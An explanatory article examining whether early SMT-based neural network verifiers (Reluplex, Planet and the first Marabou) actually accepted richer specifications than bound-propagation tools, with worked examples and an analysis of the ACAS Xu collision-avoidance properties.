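# Did SMT-based neural network verifiers offer richer specifications in practice?

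## What is a specification for a neural network, and what would make one richer?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about a trained neural network for every input in some region. Testing can't do this, because it covers only the inputs somebody tried, and a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many. A verifier therefore treats the network as a mathematical object, taking its weights and a statement about its outputs. It returns either a proof that the statement holds throughout the region or an input that violates it, though it often runs out of time before finding either.

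Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, were among the first tools to do this for networks with hundreds of neurons. Marabou followed in 2019 as Reluplex's successor. All three come from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of methods for deciding logical formulas whose basic statements are about numbers or other data. Faster verifiers based on bound propagation have since overtaken them, but the older tools have kept a reputation for accepting richer specifications. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents Reluplex and Planet as tools for "properties expressible with SMT constraints", which is a very wide class. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Planet as a method for "convex input-output properties", a narrow class because convexity, roughly speaking, rules out "or". Whether the reputation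 is fair depends on what "richer" means and on what counts as offering it.

### From a statement to a search

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive (the active phase) and 0 otherwise (the inactive phase). A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns the previous layer's values v into ReLU(Wv + b), with ReLU applied to each entry. The output layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, each output is the score of one label, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score.

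Here is a made-up classifier with two inputs, three hidden neurons and three labels, small enough to check by hand:

- Hidden neurons: h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- Scores: A = h₁ + 3, B = h₂, C = h₃ + 2

A specification states what a network's outputs must satisfy for every input in a given region. For example, a specification for this network might require label A to win for every input with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 4. A region like this, with separate lower and upper limits for each coordinate, is called a box. The example is also a case of local robustness, the property that every input within a set distance of a given input receives the same label. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) measures that distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the inputs within distance 2 of the point (2, 2) are exactly this box.

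To prove the statement, a verifier searches for an input that violates it. "A wins" means A > B and A > C, so its negation is B ≥ A or C ≥ A. The verifier therefore receives a query to find x₁ and x₂ in the box such that B ≥ A or C ≥ A. Any such input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the specification holds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives queries this same meaning in the new version of VNN-LIB, the shared file format of the field's annual competition.

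An atom is a single linear equation or inequality over the query's variables, such as x₁ ≤ 4 or B − A ≥ 0. A query is conjunctive if, apart from the network itself, it consists only of atoms joined by "and". Constraints joined by "or" form a disjunction. The query above contains one, but it splits into two conjunctive queries, one with B ≥ A and one with C ≥ A. The specification holds if both are unsatisfiable, so a tool that doesn't support "or" can check it in two runs.

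The query negates the specification, so "and" becomes "or" and "or" becomes "and". "A wins" has an "and" in the specification and an "or" in the query. For "B never has the top score", the specification is "A > B or C > B", and the query is "B ≥ A and B ≥ C". The "or" in the query is the one that makes a tool's task harder.

The network itself also contains an "or" at each ReLU, since h = max(0, z) means "z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". A case split divides a query in two by fixing one ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and the query is easy, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited reach of ordinary SMT solvers to these disjunctions. Katz and colleagues proved that even conjunctive queries are NP-complete, meaning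 that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Verification is therefore hard even with a simple specification, and a solver may use all its capacity for handling disjunctions on the network. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, remarks that the disjunctions in these problems come mostly from the ReLUs.

### Two ways to refute a query

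DPLL(T), the standard architecture of SMT solvers, splits the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver replaces each atom with a true-or-false variable and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The theory solver then takes the atoms behind that choice as one conjunction and checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all. Albarghouthi works through the formula "x ≥ 10, and either x < 0 or y ≥ 0". The SAT solver may first choose x ≥ 10 and x < 0. The theory solver finds no such x, so the SAT solver records that the pair is impossible and tries x ≥ 10 with y ≥ 0, which x = 10, y = 0 satisfies. After each failure the theory solver has to supply an explanation, which *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (2026) defines as an inconsistent subset of the chosen atoms. A small subset rules out many other choices at once. For linear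 arithmetic, the theory solver is typically the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Because the SAT solver handles the logical structure, the user may join atoms in any pattern of "and", "or" and "not", even though the theory solver handles only conjunctions.

Bound propagation refutes the query with B ≥ A by showing that A − B, a linear function of the outputs, stays above zero over the whole box. The crudest version passes intervals forward. It finds that A lies between 3 and 11 and B between 0 and 4, so A − B is at least −1, which is too weak to refute the query. Linear bound propagation also tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs. The sum inside h₁ is never negative on the box, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The sum inside h₂ runs from −4 to 4, and over that range h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Substituting both into A − B gives a lower bound of x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 1,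 which is at least 1 everywhere in the box, so no counterexample with B ≥ A exists. The same calculation for A − C gives a lower bound of only −1. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states the rule that a positive lower bound verifies the property, while any other result leaves it undecided until some refinement tightens the bound. Here it is enough to split on whether h₃ is active, because A − C equals 2x₁ + 1 when it is and x₁ + x₂ + 1 when it isn't, and both are at least 1 on the box. Alternating between bounds and splits in this way is called branch and bound.

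On paper, bound propagation seems to allow less expressive specifications than DPLL(T), which accepts any formula. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the verification problem as finding a lower bound on one linear function of the outputs, so the output side of a specification is just a list of coefficients. This difference explains why SMT-based verifiers have a reputation for offering richer specifications.

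But how a method states its problem is weak evidence about what it can express. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed how to move Boolean structure into the network. "A beats B or A beats C" holds exactly when the larger of A − B and A − C is positive, and an extra layer can compute that maximum; "and" works the same way with a minimum. Any Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs then reduces to the sign of one number. Bunel and colleagues count this as an advantage over the earlier work with Reluplex, which had to split such properties into separate queries, even though SMT-based verifiers like Reluplex are the ones reputed to offer richer specifications.

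### Five ways to ask for more

The example so far has one network, a box of inputs and a plain comparison of outputs. A specification can be richer than this in at least five ways. Each line below gives an example for the same small network and box of inputs.

1. Boolean structure: "A wins, or else B and C both stay below 2."
2. Input regions that are not boxes, and atoms that mix inputs with outputs: "A wins wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5", or "A is always greater than x₁".
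3. Constraints on hidden neurons: "Whenever h₂ is 0, C beats B."
4. Several networks, or several copies of one: "Raising x₁ and leaving x₂ alone never lowers A."
5. Nonlinear arithmetic or alternating quantifiers: "A wins wherever x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9", or "for every x₁ there is an x₂ at which C beats B".

Boolean structure is the pattern of "and", "or" and "not" that joins the atoms. A verifier without support for it can always make up for this with more runs. The negated example, "(B ≥ A or C ≥ A) and (B ≥ 2 or C ≥ 2)", expands into four conjunctive queries. With k such pairs there are 2ᵏ queries, and a good SAT solver might discard most of them without checking them one by one. Native support for "or" can therefore save a great deal of time on a heavily branched specification, but it doesn't let a verifier check any property that separate runs couldn't.

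*Reach* here means which variables a specification may constrain together: inputs, outputs, hidden neurons, or the variables of several networks. It covers items 2 to 4 on the list. If a tool's queries cannot include h₂, running more of them will not settle a claim about h₂, and the user has to change the network or the tool.

Slanted input regions turn up as soon as the quantities that matter to the user differ from the numbers that enter the network. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give an example in which the user's variables a₀ and a₁ must be positive and the network receives a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁. In terms of the network's own inputs the region is a wedge. Mixed atoms are a separate matter, because a common definition of a specification leaves no room for them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order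 Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines one as a pair, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and an atom that compares an output with an input belongs to neither. Albarghouthi has a natural case of such a comparison. A network predicts the next state of a pendulum, and the energy of the predicted state should not exceed the energy of the current one. (Energy involves a squared velocity, so this example needs nonlinear arithmetic as well.)

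One reason to constrain hidden neurons is that distance from a known input poorly describes what belongs to a class. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes using patterns of active and inactive neurons as specifications. Roy and colleagues also mention the internal encodings of encoder-decoder models and the attention mechanisms of newer architectures.

Letting a specification refer to several copies of a network is probably the easiest extension to justify. Monotonicity compares two runs of one network. In Albarghouthi's example, a house-price model should never lower the price when floor area increases. Equivalence compares two different networks, such as a large one and the smaller one meant to replace it. In 2017, Katz and colleagues defined global robustness using two copies of a network, whose scores must differ by at most ε for any two inputs within distance δ of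 each other. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to check such properties first merged the networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what anyone deploys, and that merging prevents the verifier from sharing bounds between copies.

Nonlinear arithmetic and alternating quantifiers fall under neither Boolean structure nor reach. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes both Reluplex and Planet as working with linear arithmetic over the reals, so the dispute over whether they offered richer specifications does not concern nonlinear constraints. According to Albarghouthi, the best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and adding functions such as the exponential makes the problem undecidable. Alternating quantifiers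 are excluded because a query searches for one input. That is enough to check a "for every input" property, whose negation asserts that a counterexample exists, but the negation of "for every x₁ there is an x₂" still contains a "for every". Daggitt and colleagues leave alternation out of their specification language because VNN-LIB and the solvers behind it support only satisfiability queries.

### Four meanings of "offered"

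A tool can offer richer specifications in four senses. Its algorithm may extend in theory to a wider class of formulas, the released program may accept those formulas, users may have actually posed richer questions, or the tool may have answered such questions within a reasonable time. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first is by far the easiest to make.

Reluplex already shows a gap between theory and implementation. Katz and colleagues present it as a procedure for conjunctions of atoms, and add that DPLL(T), together with a technique for handing case splits to the SAT solver, would extend it to arbitrary formulas. For their evaluation, they used a proof-of-concept program that managed the splits with what they call "a simple SMT core". Their remark about DPLL(T) doesn't establish whether this program accepted arbitrary formulas, which depends on its code and input format.

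A solver may also accept a query that it can't answer in a reasonable time. General-purpose SMT solvers take formulas with any Boolean structure, and Katz and colleagues tried four of them on two of the ACAS Xu networks, which come from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and have 300 ReLUs each. Each of the eight test queries was a simple check of whether a particular output could reach a particular value. With four hours per query, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attributed the failures to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. On this small test, the solvers with the most expressive input language did worst, even though the queries didn't need that expressiveness. Similarly, Reluplex could express global robustness but could prove it only for small networks.

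What users asked is the hardest of the four to interpret. If few users posed rich queries, they may not have needed them, or they may have learned that they would not get answers. Albarghouthi suggests that they may also not have known what to ask. He is among those in the verification community who think specification is harder than verification for this reason. Specifying what the aircraft networks should do took an expert in collision avoidance, and he doubts that even an expert would cover every corner case.

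## What could Reluplex, Planet and the first Marabou accept?

All three tools decided conjunctive queries, and none had a ready-made constraint for "or". To differing degrees, they also supported constraints on hidden neurons or on a second network. Inside each solver, these look much like constraints on an output, and the limits came mostly from how users had to pose their queries.

### Reluplex: the simplex method with repairs

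Katz and colleagues start from linear real arithmetic and add one kind of atom, ReLU(x, y), which is true when y = max(0, x). Each hidden neuron becomes two variables, one for its weighted input sum and one for its output, linked by a ReLU atom. The network is encoded as atoms joined by "and", and a linear property adds more atoms.

The simplex method stores every linear atom in the same way, whether its variables are inputs, outputs, hidden neurons or parts of two different networks. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5, it creates a new variable b, records the equation b = x₁ + x₂ and gives b an upper bound of 5. A slanted input region adds one equation, and so does a comparison between an output and an input. A constraint such as "h₂ is 0" needs no new equation, because it only changes the bounds of an existing variable.

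During the search, Reluplex holds a trial value for every variable. The equations always hold, but a value may lie outside its bounds, and the two variables of a neuron may disagree with max(0, x). Four kinds of step deal with these faults:

- An update changes the value of one variable and recalculates the variables that the equations define in terms of it.
- A pivot rewrites an equation so that the variable it used to define becomes free to change, while another variable takes its place.
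- A ReLU repair changes either the input or the output of a neuron so that the pair agrees again.
- A case split gives the input of one ReLU a lower bound of 0 in one branch and an upper bound of 0 in the other.

Once the trial values satisfy all bounds and all ReLU atoms, they are a solution. A branch fails when a variable lies outside its bounds and no other variable can change within its own bounds to bring it back. If every branch fails, the query is unsatisfiable.

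Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons p and q, and one output y. The input of p is x, the input of q is −x, and y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. So y is the absolute value of x, which equals x on the range used here. The query is whether x can be between 0 and 1 while y is between 0.5 and 1. Three helper variables, which must all equal 0, encode the equations: e₁ = p_in − x, e₂ = q_in + x and e₃ = y − p_out − q_out. Every variable starts at 0.

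| Step | Fault | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y is 0, below its lower bound of 0.5 | Update y to 0.5 | e₃ becomes 0.5 |
| 2 | e₃ must be 0 | Pivot e₃ with p_out, then set e₃ to 0 | p_out becomes 0.5 |
| 3 | p_out is 0.5, but max(0, p_in) is 0 | Repair the ReLU by setting p_in to 0.5 | e₁ becomes 0.5 |
| 4 | e₁ must be 0 | Pivot e₁ with x, then set e₁ to 0 | x becomes 0.5, and so does e₂ |
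| 5 | e₂ must be 0 | Pivot e₂ with q_in, then set e₂ to 0 | q_in becomes −0.5 |

Now x and y are both 0.5, every bound holds, and both neurons satisfy their ReLU constraints (q_out is still 0, the correct output for an input of −0.5). Reluplex has found a solution without any splits.

A small change to the query shows what splits are for. Let x run from −1 to 1 and ask for y of at least 1.5. No such input exists, but simple interval bounds can't prove this, because p_out and q_out can each reach 1, so the bounds allow a sum of 2. Splitting on p gives the proof. If p is active, x is at least 0, so q_out is 0 and y is at most 1. If p is inactive, p_out is 0 and y is again at most 1. Katz and colleagues hoped that most neurons would never need a split, so their program splits on a neuron only after trying to repair it five times.

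The split is the only branching rule in the calculus, and it applies only to ReLUs. No rule takes a formula like "B ≥ A or C ≥ A" and tries each half. For such formulas, Katz and colleagues rely on DPLL(T), with Reluplex as the theory solver. This approach is sound, so the theoretical claim to arbitrary Boolean structure is correct, but it isn't specific to Reluplex. Any procedure that reliably decides conjunctions can serve as the theory solver in such a loop, even if it can report only that the whole conjunction is impossible when it finds no solution.

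### What the Reluplex program did with its "SMT core"

The program had three parts. A modified version of GLPK, an open-source solver for linear programs, handled the simplex steps. A second component drove the search and repaired violated ReLU constraints. The third, the "simple SMT core", managed the case splits that the search needed, which Katz and colleagues call "splitting-on-demand services".

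In Reluplex these splits are choices of ReLU phase. Katz and colleagues report how many splits each property took and how deeply they were nested, and compare the depth with the 300 ReLUs in each network. If the program reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and finds that the fifth caused it, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once. SAT solvers do the same kind of conflict analysis, but Reluplex applies it to the phases of neurons. None of the three parts is a general SAT solver, and Katz and colleagues mention no way to give the core a disjunction from a specification.

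Shriver (2021) compares the input formats of different verifiers and lists Reluplex's property format as "hard-coded", meaning that users had to write each new property in the program's source code. This was less restrictive than it sounds for users who could program. They could add any linear atom over any of the variables, and they could run several conjunctive queries in a row to cover an "or". But Reluplex itself had no specification language, so this flexibility hardly counts as something it offered.

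Global robustness compares two copies of a network, which the calculus can handle because the second copy only adds variables. The property fails if two corresponding outputs, p₁ and p₂, differ by more than the permitted ε, meaning that p₁ − p₂ > ε or p₂ − p₁ > ε. A conjunctive solver can't express this "or", so it has to be handled outside the solver, with two queries for each output. A network with five outputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, would need ten.

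Later work on Reluplex also kept to conjunctions. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the tool to image classifiers with convolutional layers, but they still describe networks and their properties as conjunctions of linear formulas and ReLU constraints. They report robustness separately for each rival label. For an image of a handwritten 6, they applied Reluplex to the network's final, fully connected part and let its input features vary by up to δ. At δ = 0.2, the network could not choose any other digit. At 0.3 it could choose 5, and at 0.5 it could also choose 8. Listing the rivals separately is useful for collecting misclassified examples, which was Xu and colleagues' aim, so perhaps they lost little by not being able to combine the rivals with "or".

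### Planet: a SAT solver for the neurons

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) defines Planet's input as a network and a set of linear constraints over the network's inputs and outputs. Planet must either find an input for which the network's input and output values satisfy all the constraints, or conclude that no such input exists. Ehlers writes that the restriction to conjunctions "was done for simplicity". Users can build other Boolean combinations into the network by adding an output that is at least 0 exactly when the combination holds.

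Adding "or" might have been a bigger change than the phrase suggests, because Planet's method relies heavily on all the constraints holding at once.

Before it searches, Planet builds a linear program (a set of linear constraints with a linear quantity to minimise) that approximates the whole network. Suppose a ReLU has input c, which lies between l and u, and output d. When l is negative and u is positive, Planet replaces d = max(0, c) by three linear constraints:

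- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

These constraints describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. With l = −4 and u = 4, the last constraint becomes d ≤ (c + 4)/2, which is the bound that linear bound propagation used for h₂ in the small classifier above. Planet gets its first values for l and u from interval arithmetic. It then adds the user's constraints to the linear program, and minimises and maximises the value of every neuron in turn. This gives tighter bounds and therefore smaller triangles, and Planet can repeat the process with those.

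In the small classifier, using the user's constraints to tighten the bounds can avoid a case split. One query looks for an input with C ≥ A in the box where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 4. Since A = x₁ + x₂ + 3 on this box and C = h₃ + 2, a counterexample needs h₃ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1. The triangle for h₃ gives h₃ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 4)/2. Together these imply 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≤ 2/3 and x₂ ≤ 2. With these tighter limits, x₂ − x₁ runs from −2/3 to 2, and the new triangle gives h₃ ≤ (3(x₂ − x₁) + 2)/4. Combining this with h₃ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1 gives 7x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2, which is impossible when neither input is negative. Two rounds of bounds therefore show that no counterexample exists. The plain linear bounds needed a case split on h₃ for the same query because they were computed without the condition C ≥ A.

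The full query, "B ≥ A or C ≥ A", doesn't fit this procedure. Every solution to a linear program must satisfy all of its constraints, so if Planet added either half, it would lose the counterexamples that satisfy only the other. The user would have to run the halves separately, or follow Ehlers's advice and build the "or" into the network as a few more neurons for Planet to approximate.

If the bounds don't settle a query, Planet starts a search led by a SAT solver that learns new clauses from its failures. Ehlers uses this solver to track the states of the network's nodes, rather than to handle the Boolean structure of a specification as an ordinary SMT solver would. Each ReLU has two variables, one for each phase. A MaxPool node, which outputs the largest of its inputs, has one variable for each input, to record which of them is the largest. The small classifier would therefore have six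 SAT variables, two each for h₁, h₂ and h₃, and none for B ≥ A or C ≥ A.

Before the SAT solver chooses another phase, Planet checks whether the linear program has a solution with the phases chosen so far. If it has none, Planet looks for a small set of phases that causes the conflict. It gives each neuron's phase constraints some slack and finds the least total slack that makes the program solvable. Neurons that need no slack had no part in the conflict. Planet then removes the slack from the neuron that needed most and repeats the calculation, until the program has no solution even with the remaining slack. The SAT solver records the resulting combination of phases as forbidden, which can rule out a large part of the remaining search.

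Planet thus had more of the standard SMT machinery than Reluplex, but used all of it to reason about the network. Extending that machinery to specifications looks feasible. It would take one more SAT variable per atom, one clause for each "or", and an extra linear constraint whenever the SAT solver makes an atom true. Ehlers describes no such extension. The tightening step would also have had fewer constraints to use, since before the search begins it could only use those that hold in every case.

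Ehlers's definition allows more specifications than it may seem to. A linear constraint can include both inputs and outputs, so "A is always greater than x₁" is a valid specification. Constraints can't include hidden neurons, but a user can add an output that copies h₂ and constrain the copy. The network doesn't need regular layers as long as its connections form no loop, so two unconnected copies of a classifier count as one network. To check that raising x₁ never lowers A, a user could ask for inputs to the two copies with x₁′ ≥ x₁ and x₂′ = x₂ for which A′ is smaller than A by some margin, using only linear constraints joined by "and".

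Planet also had a file format, RLV, that held both the network and the property. *verify nn*, a collection of code from a master's thesis, uses an input format closely modelled on Planet's, although its solver is based on mixed-integer programming. Shriver also lists RLV as the property format of BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier from Bunel and colleagues. Judged by property format, the SMT-based Planet therefore had no advantage over BaB.

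### Marabou in 2019: "or" in the engine, but not in the interface

Marabou reimplemented the Reluplex approach with its own simplex solver in place of GLPK. It also gave users more ways to pose a query. They could write it in C++ and compile it into the tool, run the finished program on a network file and a property file in a simple text format, or work from Python. According to the README of Marabou 1.0, properties consist of inequalities over input and output variables, unless the user uses the Python interface. A later README, for a version with a newer default search procedure, repeats this and lists two types of query: whether the outputs stay in some range for a given range of inputs, and whether an input near a given point changes the output.

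The solver represented every neuron as a variable, as Reluplex did, so a user who worked in C++ could state a query with constraints on hidden neurons or on the variables of a second network. The text format was for more ordinary queries.

What had changed most was the treatment of nonlinear constraints. Reluplex had rules for ReLUs and nothing else. Marabou had a general template for piecewise-linear constraints, meaning constraints that become linear once one has chosen between a finite number of cases. A programmer could add a new type by supplying a few functions:

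- One function checks whether the current values satisfy the constraint. For y = max(0, x), the values x = −5 and y = 3 don't.
- Another proposes repairs, which in this example are to set x to 3 or y to 0.
- A third lists the linear cases. For y = max(x₁, x₂) they are "y = x₁ and x₁ ≥ x₂" and "y = x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁".
- A fourth derives tighter bounds. If x is at most 5, then so is max(0, x).

When repeated repairs of a constraint failed, Marabou split the constraint into a list of cases and tried them one after another. Such a list is a disjunction in which each case is a conjunction of linear atoms, so the 2019 engine could already branch on an "or" of this general form. But the tool had only two constraint types, ReLU and Max, and neither let users define their own cases.

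A user could work around this by moving the maximum, which Bunel and colleagues build into the network, to the query. One Max constraint over B − A and C − A, with a lower bound of 0, expresses "B ≥ A or C ≥ A" and leaves the network unchanged. A nested formula would take several such constraints, which makes this an inconvenient way to write specifications.

Marabou also had a component called the SMT core, but as in Reluplex, it handled case splits and there was still no general SAT solver. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the integration of full conflict-driven clause learning, the technique modern SAT solvers use to learn from failed choices, as work in progress. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) joined a state-of-the-art SAT solver to Marabou in a verifier called Picid, eight years after Katz and colleagues pointed to DPLL(T) as the route to arbitrary formulas.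 Isac and colleagues present Picid as a way to make verification more reliable, because it produces proofs that independent programs can check, rather than as a way to support richer specifications.

### When Marabou gained a disjunction constraint

Wu and colleagues state that Marabou initially supported only ReLU and Max, and they list twelve types of nonlinear constraint for version 2.0. One is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" between several conjunctions. Any Boolean combination of linear atoms can be written in this form, though the result is sometimes very long. Users can usually avoid that length because a query may join many DNF constraints with "and". This addition let users enter the Boolean structure that Katz and colleagues had promised in 2017.

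The addition came sometime between the 2019 release and the 2024 description of version 2.0, but a closer date is hard to give. Wu and colleagues compare version 2.0 with an early version that handled only ReLU and Max, but they don't say when the other types were added. The online documentation has an undated worked example, and its copyright line, "2017-2019", refers to the Marabou project as a whole.

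Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* loads a network that classifies handwritten digits and requires each of its 784 input pixels to be either 0 or 1. Each requirement is a disjunction of two equations. Splitting the query by hand would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ conjunctive queries, so the native constraint is the only practical way to express it. However, the script puts no condition on the network's outputs, so any purely black-and-white image satisfies the query. The example demonstrates the syntax but gives little evidence of how well the solver handles hundreds of disjunctions when the choice between their equations affects whether the query is satisfied.

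Most of the other types on the list describe parts of networks, such as sigmoid and other activation functions, or the rounding in networks that use low-precision arithmetic. They extend the range of networks Marabou can handle rather than the range of specifications. One other type, the bilinear constraint, could enrich a specification. It involves the product of two variables, but Marabou's complete search procedure doesn't cover it, and the tool can only approximate it with bounds and linear relaxations.

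### The three tools side by side

The table covers the tools as they first appeared, and uses the five kinds of richness from the previous section.

| Kind of richness | Reluplex (2017) | Planet (2017) | Marabou (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean structure | Possible in theory through DPLL(T); the calculus itself takes only conjunctions | Only as an extra output in the network | No disjunction constraint; Max can stand in for "or" |
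| Slanted input regions, and atoms that mix inputs with outputs | Yes, one equation per atom | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| Constraints on hidden neurons | Yes in the calculus, for users who write code | Only through an output that copies the neuron | Yes for users who write code; not in the property file |
| Several networks or copies | Yes; Katz and colleagues tried two copies | Yes, if the user merges them into one network | Yes for users who write code |
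| Nonlinear arithmetic or alternating quantifiers | No | No | No, apart from piecewise-linear constraints |

Of the first four rows, Boolean structure is the weakest for every tool, although the SMT label would lead people to expect the most from it. The rows on reach look better, but many of the entries depend on a user willing to write code or rearrange a network. The tools let such a user ask about hidden neurons or several copies of a network, but did little to help.

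### Who gives the credit, and for what

In 2017 the obvious alternatives to Reluplex and Planet were methods for one particular property, robustness. Ehlers remarks that an earlier method by Huang and colleagues concentrates on robustness and doesn't support general verification properties. Reluplex and Planet were plainly more expressive, because they accepted any set of linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, specify which manoeuvre a network should advise in a whole class of encounters, and a method designed for small regions around known inputs has no obvious way to state them. This advantage came from the generality of linear constraints and did not depend on support for "or".

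Ehlers, who created Planet, says that both Reluplex and Planet check "convex specifications". A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear constraints joined by "and" always describe a convex set, but "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3" doesn't. Urban and Miné later described Planet in the same way, as a method for convex properties. The 2018 survey's description of both tools as handling properties "expressible with SMT constraints" fits the theory that Katz and colleagues invoke, but it overstates what either program took as input.

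The most direct praise comes from Wu and colleagues, who say that Marabou is the default verifier of Vehicle because its syntax is "richer and more flexible" than that of more specialised verifiers. Vehicle is a language in which users state specifications in terms of their own problem, and a compiler translates these into queries. The judgment is informed, since Daggitt, Kokke and Komendantskaya worked on Vehicle and had to generate queries that a real tool would accept. But they also co-wrote the description of Marabou 2.0, so the judgment isn't independent. It also concerns the 2024 version of Marabou, which had a disjunction constraint and a Python interface for arbitrary linear constraints, so it isn't evidence that Reluplex, Planet or the first Marabou offered the same.

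## How many of the published ACAS Xu and robustness queries needed "or"?

The first versions of Reluplex, Planet and Marabou had no ready-made "or", which limited users only if their queries needed one. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested with Reluplex are the best evidence on this, because an appendix to their paper defines each one exactly. Six of the ten have an "or" in the query, but each of these can be replaced by eight or fewer conjunctive queries. The four properties without an "or" account for nearly all of the checks.

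### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft advice on whether to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its developers had worked mainly with a lookup table of over 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks were an experimental replacement that took up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
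- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Two more quantities determine which network to use. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the developers reduced τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, to nine values. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total.

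The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the class with the highest.

Property 3, for example, covers encounters in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In these encounters, ρ is between 1,500 and 1,800, θ is within 0.06 radians of zero, ψ is at least 3.10, and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960. For every such input, COC must not have the lowest score. The input region is a box, as in every other property except property 6, which has two.

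### Negating the ten properties

The relevant "or" is again the one in the query, after negation. A score that ties for lowest counts as lowest here. Property 3 fails if COC ≤ WL, COC ≤ WR, COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR all hold for some input in the box, which is one conjunctive query. Property 5 requires SR to have the lowest score, so it fails if WL < SR or WR < SR or SL < SR or COC < SR for some input in the box. This splits into four conjunctive queries with one comparison each.

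The table handles all ten properties alike. Katz and colleagues report the results and times but don't count queries this way. The query counts come from negating the properties' definitions by hand.

| Property | Requirement | A counterexample needs | Networks | Conjunctive queries per network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC scores at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and much slower | COC above 1,500 | 45 | 1 | Holds for 41, timeout on 4 | 110 h |
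| 2 | COC never has the highest score in the same encounters | COC highest | 36 | 1 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 h |
| 3 | No COC if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | COC lowest | 42 | 1 | Holds for all | 7.8 h |
| 4 | No COC if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly | COC lowest | 42 | 1 | Holds for all | 3.5 h |
| 5 | SR if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Any other score below SR | 1 | 4 | Holds | 5.4 h |
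| 6 | COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away | Any other score below COC, in either of two boxes | 1 | 8 | Holds | 50 h |
| 7 | No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | SL lowest or SR lowest | 1 | 2 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | COC or WL if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was WL | WR, SL or SR below both COC and WL | 1 | 3 | Fails | 11 h |
| 9 | SL if an intruder is nearby, even if the last advisory was WR | Any other score below SL | 1 | 4 | Holds | 28 h |
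| 10 | COC if the intruder is far away | Any other score below COC | 1 | 4 | Holds | 5.5 h |

A small majority of the properties contain "or", but very few of the pairs of a property and a network do. The first four properties make up 165 of the 171 pairs, each of which needs a single conjunctive query. The other six pairs need 25 queries between them, which brings the total to 190. Bunel and colleagues later took a benchmark of 188 properties from the same release without explaining the number. It is closer to 190 than to 171, so perhaps their files had already split some of the properties, but this is a guess.

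A property's wording doesn't reliably show how complex its query will be. Properties 3 and 4 say that COC is not lowest, which means that WL or WR or SL or SR has a lower score, but negating the property for the query turns this "or" into "and". Properties 5, 9 and 10 sound simpler because they name a single correct advisory, but each needs four queries.

Property 6 is the only one with an "or" in its input region. It allows θ to lie between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7. Physically, this is one continuous region, everything except a cone in front of the aircraft. It splits into two boxes only because the angle jumps from π to −π directly behind the aircraft. The condition is equivalent to |θ| ≥ 0.7, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so a user could have avoided the second box by adding them to the query.

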